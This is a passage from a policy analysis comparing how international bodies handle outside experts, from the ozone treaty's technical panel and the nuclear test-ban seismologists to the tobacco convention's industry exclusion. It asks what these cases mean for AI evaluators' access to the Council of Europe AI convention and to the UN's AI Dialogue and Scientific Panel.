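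The United States had a seat in the drafting group, and everyone wanted its signature, but it failed to stop the exemption. It is hard to believe that an NGO with observer status would have succeeded. The administration may have found its position easier to give up than to defend, since it was very unlikely to refuse to sign over the issue, but that does not strengthen the case for observers. An NGO would have had a better chance of changing this result in EU capitals, while governments were still settling the scope of the AI Act.

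### Closed rooms among democracies

In Strasbourg, established democracies proposed closing the drafting and argued for it, and no member state held out against it, although the record of the UN's Committee on NGOs might suggest that mainly autocracies close meetings. Russia was no longer a member of the Council of Europe, and China was not in the talks. The Council has used both open and closed drafting before. Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes contrast its closed work on the 2001 cybercrime convention with the open revision of its data protection convention.

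Unlike Russia's objections in the cyber talks, which targeted particular organisations, the Strasbourg rule applied to every outside group whatever its views. It also let them all stay in the plenary and comment on drafts. An evaluator with unwelcome findings would be much safer under that rule, but it would still be completely excluded from the drafting, and the government responsible might be one that supports civil society participation in New York.

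### The treaty and its follow-up body in late 2026

The treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Fifteen Council of Europe members have signed, but none has ratified. The EU ratified on 15 May, after the European Parliament voted 455 to 101 in favour (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

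A new committee, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), looks after the treaty in the meantime. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) promote "the widest participation of civil society", though observers have no vote and pay their own expenses. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), the committee had admitted 34 organisations by the end of its first meeting in April. These apparently include 24 that had observed the treaty talks, among them the ICC, CAIDP and AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are also on the list. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known testers of advanced AI models, are not on it, but they may not have applied.

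Türkiye objected to the application from the International Network Against Cyber Hate, and on 16 April the committee unanimously accepted the objection. The Netherlands had the case reopened the next day. States then could not agree whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, and postponed the question to a written procedure in June. A single objection can evidently delay an applicant at the Council of Europe too, although here a higher body can take up the case.

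Once the treaty enters into force, a Conference of the Parties will oversee it and write its own rules of procedure, which will cover much of what outsiders may do there. As of December 2026, the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET)* page described the conference as a future body. Hoxtell expects the parties that ratify first to have the most say over its rules. So far only the EU has ratified, and in January 2023 it argued for keeping the drafting group closed.

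## Expert panels, national delegations and conflict-of-interest rules in other treaties

At least two law professors took part in the Strasbourg talks as members of their governments' delegations, so no committee had to accredit them. Other treaties have relied much more heavily on experts chosen by governments. The ozone treaty has a standing panel of technical experts, and seismologists spent almost two decades working on a system to monitor nuclear tests before states negotiated a full test ban. Small island states have put foreign lawyers on their climate delegations. Companies can use the same routes, and the parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention have tried to close them to the tobacco industry.

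### Why industry engineers joined the ozone panel

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. States must review the restrictions at least every four years with advice from expert panels. One panel, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, reports on how far and how fast users could switch to alternatives.

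Earlier studies had underestimated how far CFC use could be cut. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* describes two from 1979, by the Rand Corporation and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. They put the largest achievable cut in American use at 25 and 50 percent, whatever the price. People who thought larger cuts were possible could not prove it, because the companies had the technical knowledge. The ozone treaty had reduced these chemicals by 95 percent within 15 years.

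The organisers of the new panel, working in some haste in late 1988, therefore recruited from industry. They set up a workgroup for each kind of use, such as refrigeration, solvents or foams, and filled the groups mostly with people from companies that used the chemicals. Experts from governments, universities and NGOs joined too. Negotiators mistrusted the companies that made CFCs after years of obstruction, so those companies could not take part until 1990, when the panel had finished its first assessment.

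Companies do not normally lend their best engineers to people who are working out how to restrict them. According to the essay, they did so here because states had already agreed to halve CFC use and many people were calling for deeper cuts. Companies that used CFCs needed alternatives quickly, and a workgroup protected from antitrust law had more expertise than even the largest firm. The engineers also learned where new markets were opening and enjoyed working with the best people from rival firms. The binding limit came before the cooperation, so an AI company without a comparable limit would have much less reason to lend its staff to an international panel.

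The organisers controlled bias by choosing members who understood each other's work but had competing interests. Engineers who promoted different substitutes served together. Firms that made substitutes wanted a fast transition, while firms that would have to pay for it did not want it to be too fast. Members could spot each other's exaggerated claims and had a reason to point them out.

The essay argues for copying this model in climate policy, but it also reports failures. When participants believed they could block further controls, few took part seriously and the reports were weak. Experts also withheld information when a judgement could bring a particular firm large gains or losses.

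### Who can block a panel member

States now have a good deal of control over the panel's membership. Under UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, individual states nominate its 18 to 22 members, and the meeting of all the parties appoints them for up to four years. About half should come from developing countries. The technical committees below the panel have about 20 members each. Their co-chairs appoint the members, but every nomination requires full consultation with the relevant government. According to UNEP's *TEAP Primer*, the secretariat posts the panel's nomination forms so that other states can review and discuss them.

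An expert's own government can keep them off the panel by not nominating them. Other states can oppose an appointment when the parties meet, but they have no formal say over ordinary committee members.

Once appointed, the panel's members serve in a personal capacity, as members of the UN's AI panel do, and may not take instructions from governments, companies or NGOs. Observers may not attend the meetings, and drafts go only to members and people they designate. But anyone may send in information, and the panel can invite them to present it. The panel forwards its committees' reports to the parties without changing their substance. In return for this independence, the panel may not recommend policy.

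The conflict-of-interest rules are designed for a panel on which many members will have conflicts. Every year, members disclose their jobs, shares, patents and research funding, and who paid for their work on the panel. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict. The panel can exclude a member who has a conflict from a defined piece of work and keep them for the rest. Members may withhold commercially confidential information, but must then stay out of all discussion of the subject. Under similar rules, an AI evaluator who had signed a confidentiality agreement with one developer could serve on a panel and step aside when it discussed that developer's systems.

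The panel's current terms date from 2012. In its early years the organisers chose the participants with little political oversight, which made it much more effective, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Its best-known successes come from that period, so they are evidence for a looser arrangement than the one it has today.

### How the halon phase-out moved from 2000 to 1994

In London in 1990, states agreed that developed countries would phase out halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, by 2000. A year later they asked the panel to evaluate an earlier phase-out date for the controlled chemicals, such as 1997.

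UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991) drew on a technology report by 240 experts from 38 countries. The experts found that a 1997 phase-out of halons was feasible if essential users relied mainly on recycled supplies. The halon committee had not explicitly considered an earlier date, but it had estimated that the "bank", the halon already in existing equipment, was very large. For one of the two main halons, the bank might be enough to maintain existing systems for up to 45 years after production ended.

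The phase-out dates presented to negotiators became earlier during 1992. UNEP's *Report Of The Sixth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* records that in April the panel's co-chair, Stephen Andersen, told them that a phase-out was feasible by 1996 or even earlier if countries managed their banks well. UNEP's *Report Of The Seventh Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1992) records that in July an informal team working on the banks put the earliest technically feasible date at 1 January 1994. UNEP's executive director proposed ending production by 1994 and consumption by 1995, while some delegations wanted 1996 for both.

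The parties met in Copenhagen that November. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992) says that the chairman of the assessment panels told them halon production could end by 1995 or earlier. The parties adopted the new schedule by consensus, setting 1 January 1994 as the end date for halon production.

This is unusually good evidence of expert influence, because the treaty uses the date the informal team had given four months earlier, which is three years before the date in the panel's written findings. The panel's main contribution was probably its estimate of the bank, which made it much easier to believe that hospitals, aircraft and armies would not run out of halon. States also had other reasons to act sooner, since scientists had found that ozone loss was more serious than it had seemed in 1990, and halon use was already falling rapidly. They might have chosen an earlier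 date without the panel, but they would have taken a bigger risk.

The panel also helped hold states to the new date. It reviewed the first requests for exemptions in UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993) and found that none met the criteria. Some of the uses did not require halon, and existing stocks were sufficient.

The panel's advice may have carried over so well into the negotiations partly because the same people worked on both. Steve Lee-Bapty of the United Kingdom co-chaired the panel for the 1991 assessment and the working group where states negotiated the new schedule. The agenda for April 1992 listed him as a presenter of the panel's report to the meeting he was chairing. Under the current terms, panel members may not be current representatives of a party, so he could not hold both roles if he represented his government.

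Methyl bromide, a pesticide, shows how much depended on the experts agreeing. In July 1992 Andersen told delegates that substitutes could replace between 30 and 90 percent of its use on soil, and that the range was wide because the experts disagreed. Many governments said the chemical was essential to their farm exports. Almost every developing country that spoke wanted more research first, and many said there was still too little information to control it at all. In Copenhagen the parties added it to the treaty but only froze its use in developed countries.

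The ozone treaty reverses the Strasbourg arrangement by closing the expert panels to outsiders and admitting them to the meetings of states. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and several DuPont companies attended the Copenhagen meeting as observers. One environmental group told the parties that it would be useful to have such groups on the panels, which suggests that they had few or no seats there.

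### Seismologists and the test ban

A ban on underground nuclear tests is hard to enforce unless someone can tell explosions from earthquakes at a great distance. Governments asked scientists about this long before they were ready to agree on a ban. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a July 1958 conference in Geneva at which the British delegation proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors. The partial ban of 1963 did not cover underground tests.

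In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could cooperate in detecting seismic events. Its members came from governments. A progress report by the Conference on Disarmament (1986) records the group's 21st session, chaired by Ola Dahlman of Sweden. A later report by the Conference lists the states that attended. Experts from seven countries outside the conference, including Norway and Switzerland, took part at their own request and on the basis of earlier invitations. The only other participant it lists is the World Meteorological Organization, which had helped with one of the trials.

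A seismologist therefore needed a government's support, and one from a non-member country also needed an invitation from the conference, which any single member could have blocked because the conference works by consensus. But many of the delegates were working researchers. Svein Mykkeltveit, for example, had worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research institute, since 1979. He became a delegate for Norway in 1986, led the planning of the group's third trial and advised the foreign ministry on the test ban.

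The group held trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third, much larger one in 1995. Stations around the world recorded earthquakes and other events and exchanged the data, and data centres tried to work out what had happened and where. *GSETT 3* describes the plan for the third trial, which was to collect, distribute and process the data quickly under realistic operating conditions. Such a trial could reveal problems that would not be visible in a paper design, such as a station reporting late or a data centre falling behind.

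States finally negotiated a comprehensive ban between 1994 and 1996. The group gave the negotiating committee a report on seismic monitoring in March 1994, near the start of the talks. In January 1996, while the talks were still under way, *Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal, 1996) drew lessons from the third trial for the permanent monitoring system. The group's final report on the trial followed that August.

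The treaty provides for 50 primary seismic stations that send data continuously, 120 auxiliary stations that send it on request, and an international centre to process the results. This text is clearly linked to the third trial, which had used the same two-level design. Negotiators therefore had a working version to copy when they had to agree on an annex listing stations.

The experts could not make states want a ban, though. They had been working for 18 years when the negotiations opened, and the end of the Cold War probably did more to start the talks than any seismic data. The experts also could not prevent India from blocking agreement on the final text in Geneva. Supporters of the text took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote.

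Scientists without government backing had to contribute from outside the official group. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation with no seat in the group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The agreement showed directly that the Soviet government would accept foreign instruments on its territory.

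### The climate panel and its summaries

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research for governments. Governments and the panel's observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by governments chooses among the nominees. Observer organisations can therefore nominate an expert whose own government is hostile, an option the ozone panel does not offer.

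Governments have more control over the text than over the authors. They and other experts comment on drafts of the full report, and the authors must document their responses. Government representatives then negotiate the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to check that it still matches the chapters. A state cannot remove an author through this process, but it can hold up a sentence until it is reworded or deleted. In 2014, for example, governments objected to figures that sorted emissions by countries' income and removed them from the summary on cutting emissions, though the figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

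An early-2000s article in Issues in Science and Technology favored the ozone model over the IPCC's. It called the IPCC's procedure unwieldy and objected that an intergovernmental body controlled the most prominent part of the work. It rated the IPCC's assessments of atmospheric science highly but found those on cutting emissions broad, uneven and of little practical use, partly because hardly anyone from industry took part.

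A good argument for government approval is that a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in a negotiation a year later. The ozone panel can do without such approval because its questions are narrower. Whether hospitals have enough halon is easier to settle than how fast the world economy can stop burning coal, and fewer governments feel threatened by the answer.

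The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, shortly before the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention. Later assessments have come out every five to eight years, so they seldom arrive when delegates need an answer. The reports' effect on states' targets is hard to separate from other influences, but their technical findings are sometimes written into law. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, for example, requires countries to compare greenhouse gases using the warming values that the IPCC has accepted, although negotiators decided for themselves how much to cut emissions.

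### Foreign experts on small delegations

States can put outside experts on their delegations, and no other state can veto them. Small island states have made good use of this freedom, since many had only a few officials to cover dozens of parallel meetings at a climate conference. From the early 1990s, lawyers from a London organisation now known as the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development advised the Alliance of Small Island States, and some of them sat on its members' delegations. More recently, scientists have given similar help, notably through the research institute Climate Analytics.

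In 1994 the alliance proposed the first draft of a protocol to the climate convention. It would have required developed countries to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted three years later, required an average cut of about 5 percent by 2008–2012. Good legal advice helped these very small countries submit a complete proposal before the large countries had written theirs, but it did not give them the power to get it accepted.

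The alliance had more success with its demand, first made by 2009, that states try to limit warming to 1.5°C. The 2015 Paris Agreement includes the figure as a goal to pursue. Outside scientists supplied supporting analysis, but it is hard to say how much credit they deserve, since more than a hundred countries had come to support the goal and the islands' moral claim was strong without any modelling.

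The arrangement has a weakness as a model for independent advice. The government decides what its advisers may say and can drop them at any time. Other delegations may not know who wrote a proposal or who is paying the writers.

### Rationing places in Copenhagen

The value of a delegation badge was clearest at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. The venue could hold about 15,000 people, but far more had registered. The secretariat first required NGO observers to carry a second pass as well as their badges, and gave each organisation a limited number of passes. It then cut the total sharply as heads of government arrived, so only a small fraction of the registered observers could enter during the last days.

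A fire limit and a security plan were enough to produce this result, whether or not anyone objected to an organisation's views. The cuts fell on observers and hardly affected delegates, so an NGO expert with a seat on a delegation could stay while colleagues from the same organisation waited outside. They also came at the worst time for anyone hoping to comment on the final text. Large organisations could choose whom to send in, but a group with only one specialist in Copenhagen could not.

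### Company staff with government badges

Companies benefit from the same freedom that lets island states bring in lawyers. Transparency International's *Lack of transparency over lobbying at UN climate talks undermines public trust* examined the 1,773 fossil fuel lobbyists that campaigners counted at the 2024 conference in Baku. Almost 70 percent had badges issued by states, either as delegation members or on "overflow" badges, which governments can give to additional people. Officially, 339 of them were state negotiators.

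The campaigners belong to Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of more than 450 organisations that wants these companies excluded. The Wire's *There are 1600 fossil fuel lobbyists at COP30* describes how the coalition repeated the count at the November 2025 conference in Belém, going through the provisional list of participants name by name and finding 1,602 fossil fuel lobbyists. The Wire wrongly called this a record number. The figure for Baku was higher, but the lobbyists' share of participants was a record. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Fossil fuel lobbyists flood COP30 climate talks in Brazil* (2025) puts that share at one in 25, a 12 percent increase on the year before.

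The types of badges fossil-fuel lobbyists used seem to have changed more between Baku and Belém than the headline figure did. Particle.news' *NGO Tally Finds 1,602 Fossil-Fuel Affiliates at COP30 in Belém* lists about 600 lobbyists on overflow badges and another 164 on government badges, together just under half of the total, compared with almost 70 percent in Baku. If the two counts used the same categories, companies relied less on governments to get into the Belém talks, possibly because of the publicity about Baku.

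These numbers count people by employer, which is weak evidence of what they did. Some of these people work for state-owned oil companies, and their governments would have consulted them anyway. A count by employer would also have classed many members of the ozone panel as lobbyists. The important difference is that the ozone panel's members disclose their interests every year, work beside people with opposing interests and step aside when they have a conflict, while a negotiator from an oil company can sit on a delegation without doing any of this.

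Participants with the most access to the climate talks face the weakest disclosure rules. Since 2023 the secretariat has asked people to state their affiliation when they register, but Particle.news reports that government badge holders in Belém faced fewer disclosure requirements than other participants. States are reluctant to let a secretariat question their choice of delegates, and an island government with foreign lawyers on its team might have its own reasons to resist. The dispute continued into 2026. Before that November's conference in Turkey, Transparency International's climate campaigner, Suba (2026), argued in *Why COP31 must break free from fossil fuel influence* that the fossil fuel industry was still delaying progress.

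### Article 5.3 and the tobacco industry

The parties to the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control have gone furthest in excluding people for conflicts of interest. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's "commercial and vested interests", as Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4* paraphrases it.

Expert evidence helped to produce this rule. In 2000, shortly before formal negotiations began, a committee of experts appointed by the WHO used tobacco companies' internal documents to show that the companies had worked for years to undermine the WHO's tobacco programme, partly through scientists and organisations whose links to them were hidden. In the preamble to the treaty, adopted in 2003, states recognised the need to be alert to industry efforts to subvert tobacco control. The committee's report probably influenced the treaty,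 although the documents had already become public through lawsuits in the United States and would have reached negotiators anyway.

Guidelines that the parties adopted in 2008 for applying the article describe the conflict between the tobacco industry's interests and public health as fundamental and irreconcilable. Under the guidelines, governments should meet the industry only when necessary to regulate it, and should do so openly. Their delegations should not include anyone who works for the industry or for a body that furthers its interests. The same principles apply to state-owned tobacco companies.

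The parties decide on each application for observer status after the secretariat reviews it. WHO FCTC (2025), a document for the latest conference, lists the grounds for rejecting an NGO, which include taking money from the tobacco industry, having a vested interest in it or being affiliated with it. Intergovernmental organisations face a similar test. An NGO can also be rejected because it works in only one country. This ground is unrelated to conflicts of interest and could exclude a small national research group with no industry links.

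This rule is much better than the one in the UN's cyber talks because it names the disqualifying facts in advance, and an applicant can use its accounts to answer a claim about its funding. It also leaves most of the meeting open. Génération Sans Tabac's *COP11*, by a French anti-tobacco group, points out that accredited journalists and civil society observers without industry ties may attend.

The rule is weaker for delegations because the guidelines are recommendations and each government applies them to itself. China's delegation has in the past included officials from its State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, which oversees the state tobacco company. *Tobacco industry targets WHO FCTC COP and MOP negotiations*, by the Southeast Asian campaign alliance SEATCA, lists trying to place sympathetic people on delegations among the industry's tactics.

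The latest conference, in Geneva in November 2025, brought together 160 parties. PAHO's *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment and liability* (2025) presents it as a success. *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) describes how industry pressure and stand-offs between governments held up decisions on new products and pollution. Both accounts can be right, since the parties did agree on environmental harm and liability. If the industry did exert this pressure, excluding its staff from the room did not remove its influence, which probably reached the conference through national governments. But governments also sincerely disagree about newer products such as e-cigarettes, so campaigners may be blaming the industry for some ordinary disagreement.

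### Dissenting researchers

That disagreement is behind the main objection to Article 5.3. Some researchers think smokers who cannot quit should be encouraged to switch to e-cigarettes or other less harmful products. They and their supporters complain that the treaty's conferences treat this position as the industry's and shut out the people who hold it. GSTHR's *Tobacco harm reduction and the FCTC*, a briefing from a project that promotes this approach, questions whether the treaty is meeting its objectives and criticizes how the conferences work.

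The published grounds concern money, affiliation and vested interests, so a university scientist with no industry funding could favour e-cigarettes and still pass. They therefore do not support the simplest form of the complaint. In practice the rule probably excludes supporters of e-cigarettes more than opponents, because tobacco companies now sell these products and have paid for a lot of the work that supports them. For example, the organisation that runs GSTHR has received grants from a foundation that Philip Morris International set up with its own money. The foundation described itself as independent, and the researchers may believe everything they write, but they would still fail the funding test.

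If such groups have sound evidence, excluding them may mean that delegates hear it only from governments that already agree with it. The parties could reduce this risk by accepting written evidence from anyone who declares their funding, as the ozone panel accepts information from people it would not appoint. But they have a strong reason to be cautious, because tobacco companies spent decades paying for research that made the dangers of smoking look uncertain, and a busy delegate cannot easily tell that kind of work from honest dissent.

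The ozone and tobacco treaties treat industry in opposite ways, and the difference makes sense. A refrigerator company could comply with a ban on CFCs and still sell refrigerators, so it stood to gain from finding a substitute. A cigarette company has no comparable way to comply with a policy of ending tobacco use. Even the ozone panel's organisers kept CFC producers out until CFC users had finished the first assessment.

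AI developers do not fit neatly into either category. They could sell safer systems under a strict treaty, but some limits might stop them from selling their most profitable ones. They also know things about those systems that nobody else does. A funding test as strict as the tobacco treaty's would also exclude evaluators that take money from developers, even if their work is careful.

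## How the international AI bodies admit outsiders

AI developers, digital rights groups and laboratories that test AI systems all needed the same documents to register for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Each organisation had to provide a signed nomination letter and a copy of each participant's passport or identity card. The organisers' listed requirements did not include consultative status, a funding test like the tobacco treaty's, or a round of objections by states. More than 1,000 outside organisations took part.

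Two weeks later, the UN's cyber talks opened in New York without the 50 organisations that states had blocked. Egriselda López of El Salvador chaired those talks and had also co-chaired the Dialogue, so the contrast had little to do with who chaired. The Dialogue in Geneva had different access rules and no text for delegates to agree on.

### Registration and speaking time in Geneva

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), created the Dialogue as a forum "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders". The resolution does not define a relevant stakeholder, so the organisers decided who qualified through the registration process. According to the United Nations registration page, they reviewed every request and did not accept individuals without an organisation. A self-employed evaluator would therefore have had to register through someone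 else's organisation.

The Dialogue's procedure protects applicants from a hostile government better than the rule in the cyber talks does, because no state has a formal right to object. But it is also harder to check, because the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue gives the number of participants but not the number of refusals. In the cyber talks, the chair at least has to circulate the objections.

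The co-chairs' summary lists more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* reports over 4,200 participants. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation that helped pay for travel, reports around 4,000. The larger figures may include people who came for the AI for Good summit, which opened in the same building on the second day.

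The programme in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* allotted governments two hours for statements on the first morning and everyone else one hour. Divided equally among 1,000 organisations, that hour would have given each less than four seconds. The four thematic sessions gave outsiders more opportunities. A government and an outside representative co-chaired each session, and UN Transcripts shows that states and outsiders spoke from a list they had joined in advance. The 59 side events had about 100 additional speakers and moderators.

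Five civil society coalitions wrote the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which praises the co-chairs but criticises how few chances outsiders had to deal directly with governments. The coalitions want the organisers to confirm speakers properly and to settle any change of format at least two weeks ahead. They also want a way for attendees who did not get to speak to give their views, and help with visas, especially for participants from the Global South. Visas may matter more at the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

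Contributing in writing was easier. The UN received 1,532 submissions before the meeting. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. The submissions had a much wider geographic spread than the organisations that protested against the cyber objections, which were mostly Western.

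The UN says the submissions informed the agenda, but any other effect is hard to see. The co-chairs listed four areas of "emerging convergence": the promise of AI, the divides between countries, human rights, and international cooperation. None mentions independent testing. Aneja and Gupta want formal ways for evidence from civil society and affected communities to shape the Dialogue's findings.

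The United States was absent from the Dialogue in Geneva. An American delegate had told the General Assembly in February that the Dialogue and the UN's Scientific Panel on AI were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to figures in the Panel's report, American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025. Evaluators in Geneva could therefore meet officials from most of the world's governments, but not from the government with the most power over the leading developers.

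### How states rewrote the access rule

Costa Rica and Spain ran the negotiations on the resolution from January to August 2025. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) records that they consulted outsiders on 18 February, before a draft resolution existed. They consulted outsiders again on 2 April, two weeks after publishing the first draft. Formal consultations had ended by mid-June, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), although states were still arguing about the text.

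Some of the early comments closely match the final text. The first draft called the Dialogue an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform". The business association ICC (2025) feared this would lead to separate discussions for governments and for everyone else, and proposed "governments and all relevant stakeholders" instead. Seven civil society groups objected to the same phrase in ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025). The final resolution uses the ICC's wording almost exactly.

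The ICC had taken that wording from the Global Digital Compact, which states had agreed to in 2024, and diplomats often settle disputes by returning to language they have already accepted. The comments may have helped, but states could easily accept them. The civil society groups also complained that "relevant stakeholders" was ambiguous and gave them no structured role. This was harder to address, and the final text did not fix it.

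The table compares two parts of the resolution across its drafts. Its sources are CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* for the first revision, Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* for the third, and the drafts themselves for the second and fourth.

| Draft (2025) | Outsiders in the Dialogue | Text for states to agree on |
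| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, 19 March | Open to "relevant stakeholders" | None; the co-chairs write a summary |
| Revision 1, 15 May | Multi-stakeholder thematic discussions | A declaration for the General Assembly to adopt |
| Revision 2, 4 June | A multi-stakeholder plenary; thematic discussions no longer labelled | A chapter on AI in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Revision 3, 24 June | No reported change | A separate resolution on AI governance |
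| Revision 4, 17 July | As in revision 2 | A declaration that governments negotiate and outsiders may endorse |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As in revision 2 | "Common understandings" agreed between governments |

The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* alarmed Global Partners Digital, which thought it reduced outsiders' role to one plenary segment. The organisation also reported that the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, wanted member states to have primacy. In practice, the thematic sessions in Geneva were open to outsiders, who also co-chaired them. But the resolution does not require this, and the UN decides the format of each Dialogue separately. Global Partners Digital now rates the process "partly open", meaning civil society faces medium barriers to taking part.

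### Paragraph 8

CADE reports in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* that the idea of a General Assembly resolution on AI governance was contentious, and that paragraph 8, which addresses it, changed more than any other part of the text between the last draft and adoption.

On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors in charge of the talks, put what was supposed to be the final draft under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a state objects by a deadline. States had until one o'clock the next afternoon to object, which hardly gave outsiders time to comment usefully. The wording changed again before the General Assembly adopted the text, so at least one state had presumably objected.

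Under the adopted paragraph, governments will hold consultations, led by the second Dialogue's co-chairs, to settle "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. The consultations must take account of earlier Dialogues' summaries and outsiders' contributions. The result will go to the review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. States have therefore reserved for themselves the only part of the Dialogue's work that requires their agreement. Outsiders can submit contributions, but the paragraph does not entitle them to attend the consultations or see a draft.

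The fourth revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* would have let outsiders endorse a finished declaration, and a company might have valued the publicity. The adopted version lets them contribute instead, which is probably better for evaluators because a contribution can still affect the wording. How much better will depend on whether the two co-chairs appointed in October 2026, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, publish drafts for comment or work only from submissions already in the archive.

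### Joining the Scientific Panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a much smaller body with an unusually open admission process. Resolution 79/325 required the Secretary-General to hold an open call, so candidates, unlike members of the ozone panel, did not need a government to nominate them. More than 2,600 people were considered for the 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General recommended a list of members, whom the General Assembly appointed for three years. At most two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are not eligible.

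The appointments would normally have passed without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank.

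The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine had no separate vote on him. This protects experts whose work annoys a government, because a state that wants to exclude one of them has to persuade the Assembly to reject all 40. A well-founded objection to one person is just as likely to fail. The Secretary-General's choice of 40 names from 2,600 was therefore the decisive step, and the Assembly did not vote on candidates left off the list.

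The resolution gives people outside the Panel no right to attend its meetings or comment on its drafts. It says only that the Panel may "consult informally" with outside experts. The first draft of the resolution would have let the Panel's leading members invite outside experts to work with its working groups, but the second revision did not mention them.

Evaluators can still get their findings to the Panel by publishing them, since its job is to synthesise existing research. They need permission to publish only from developers whose confidentiality terms they have accepted.

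### What the Panel reported about independent testing

The Panel's preliminary report, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), came out on 1 July, in time for the Dialogue. It makes a stronger case for third-party evaluators than any access rule does. It finds that developers largely design the methods for evaluating the safety of their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. The Panel concludes that without the kind of standardised, independent third-party assessment that drug and aircraft makers face, assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

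The report calls the institutions needed for independent assessment "embryonic". Its example of why model access matters is a classifier that researchers can train on a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can check such a classifier on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves.

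Evaluators have an interest in saying all this, so it helps them that a UN body with members from every region has said it too. But the Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy. It can tell states that independent assessment is missing, and states must then decide whether to give evaluators a place in any institution that provides it.

### Whether the Panel itself is independent

A week after the report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had not established its own independence. The report lists its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but omits the amounts and conditions of their donations. It also omits declarations of members' interests and any explanation of how the Panel chose its topics or handled disagreements. The secretariat is housed in a UN office with its own policy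 mandate.

Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. Dignum also sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the Panel.

Their point about conflicts of interest is the most convincing. Resolution 79/325 requires candidates to disclose conflicts when they are nominated and afterwards, whereas the second revision only encouraged disclosure. But the resolution does not require the disclosures to be published. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual forms, while the climate panel keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. Because many of the leading experts in AI work for AI companies or receive money from them, readers have good reason to want the disclosures made public.

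They also ask whether governments filter the Panel's conclusions, as they do with the climate panel's summaries. The Panel is more independent in this respect than they acknowledge. The report states that the members had full discretion over its content, and the resolution provides for discussions with the General Assembly up to twice a year but not for line-by-line approval. States do have less direct influence over the Panel, because they may reconsider its terms of reference during the 2027 review.

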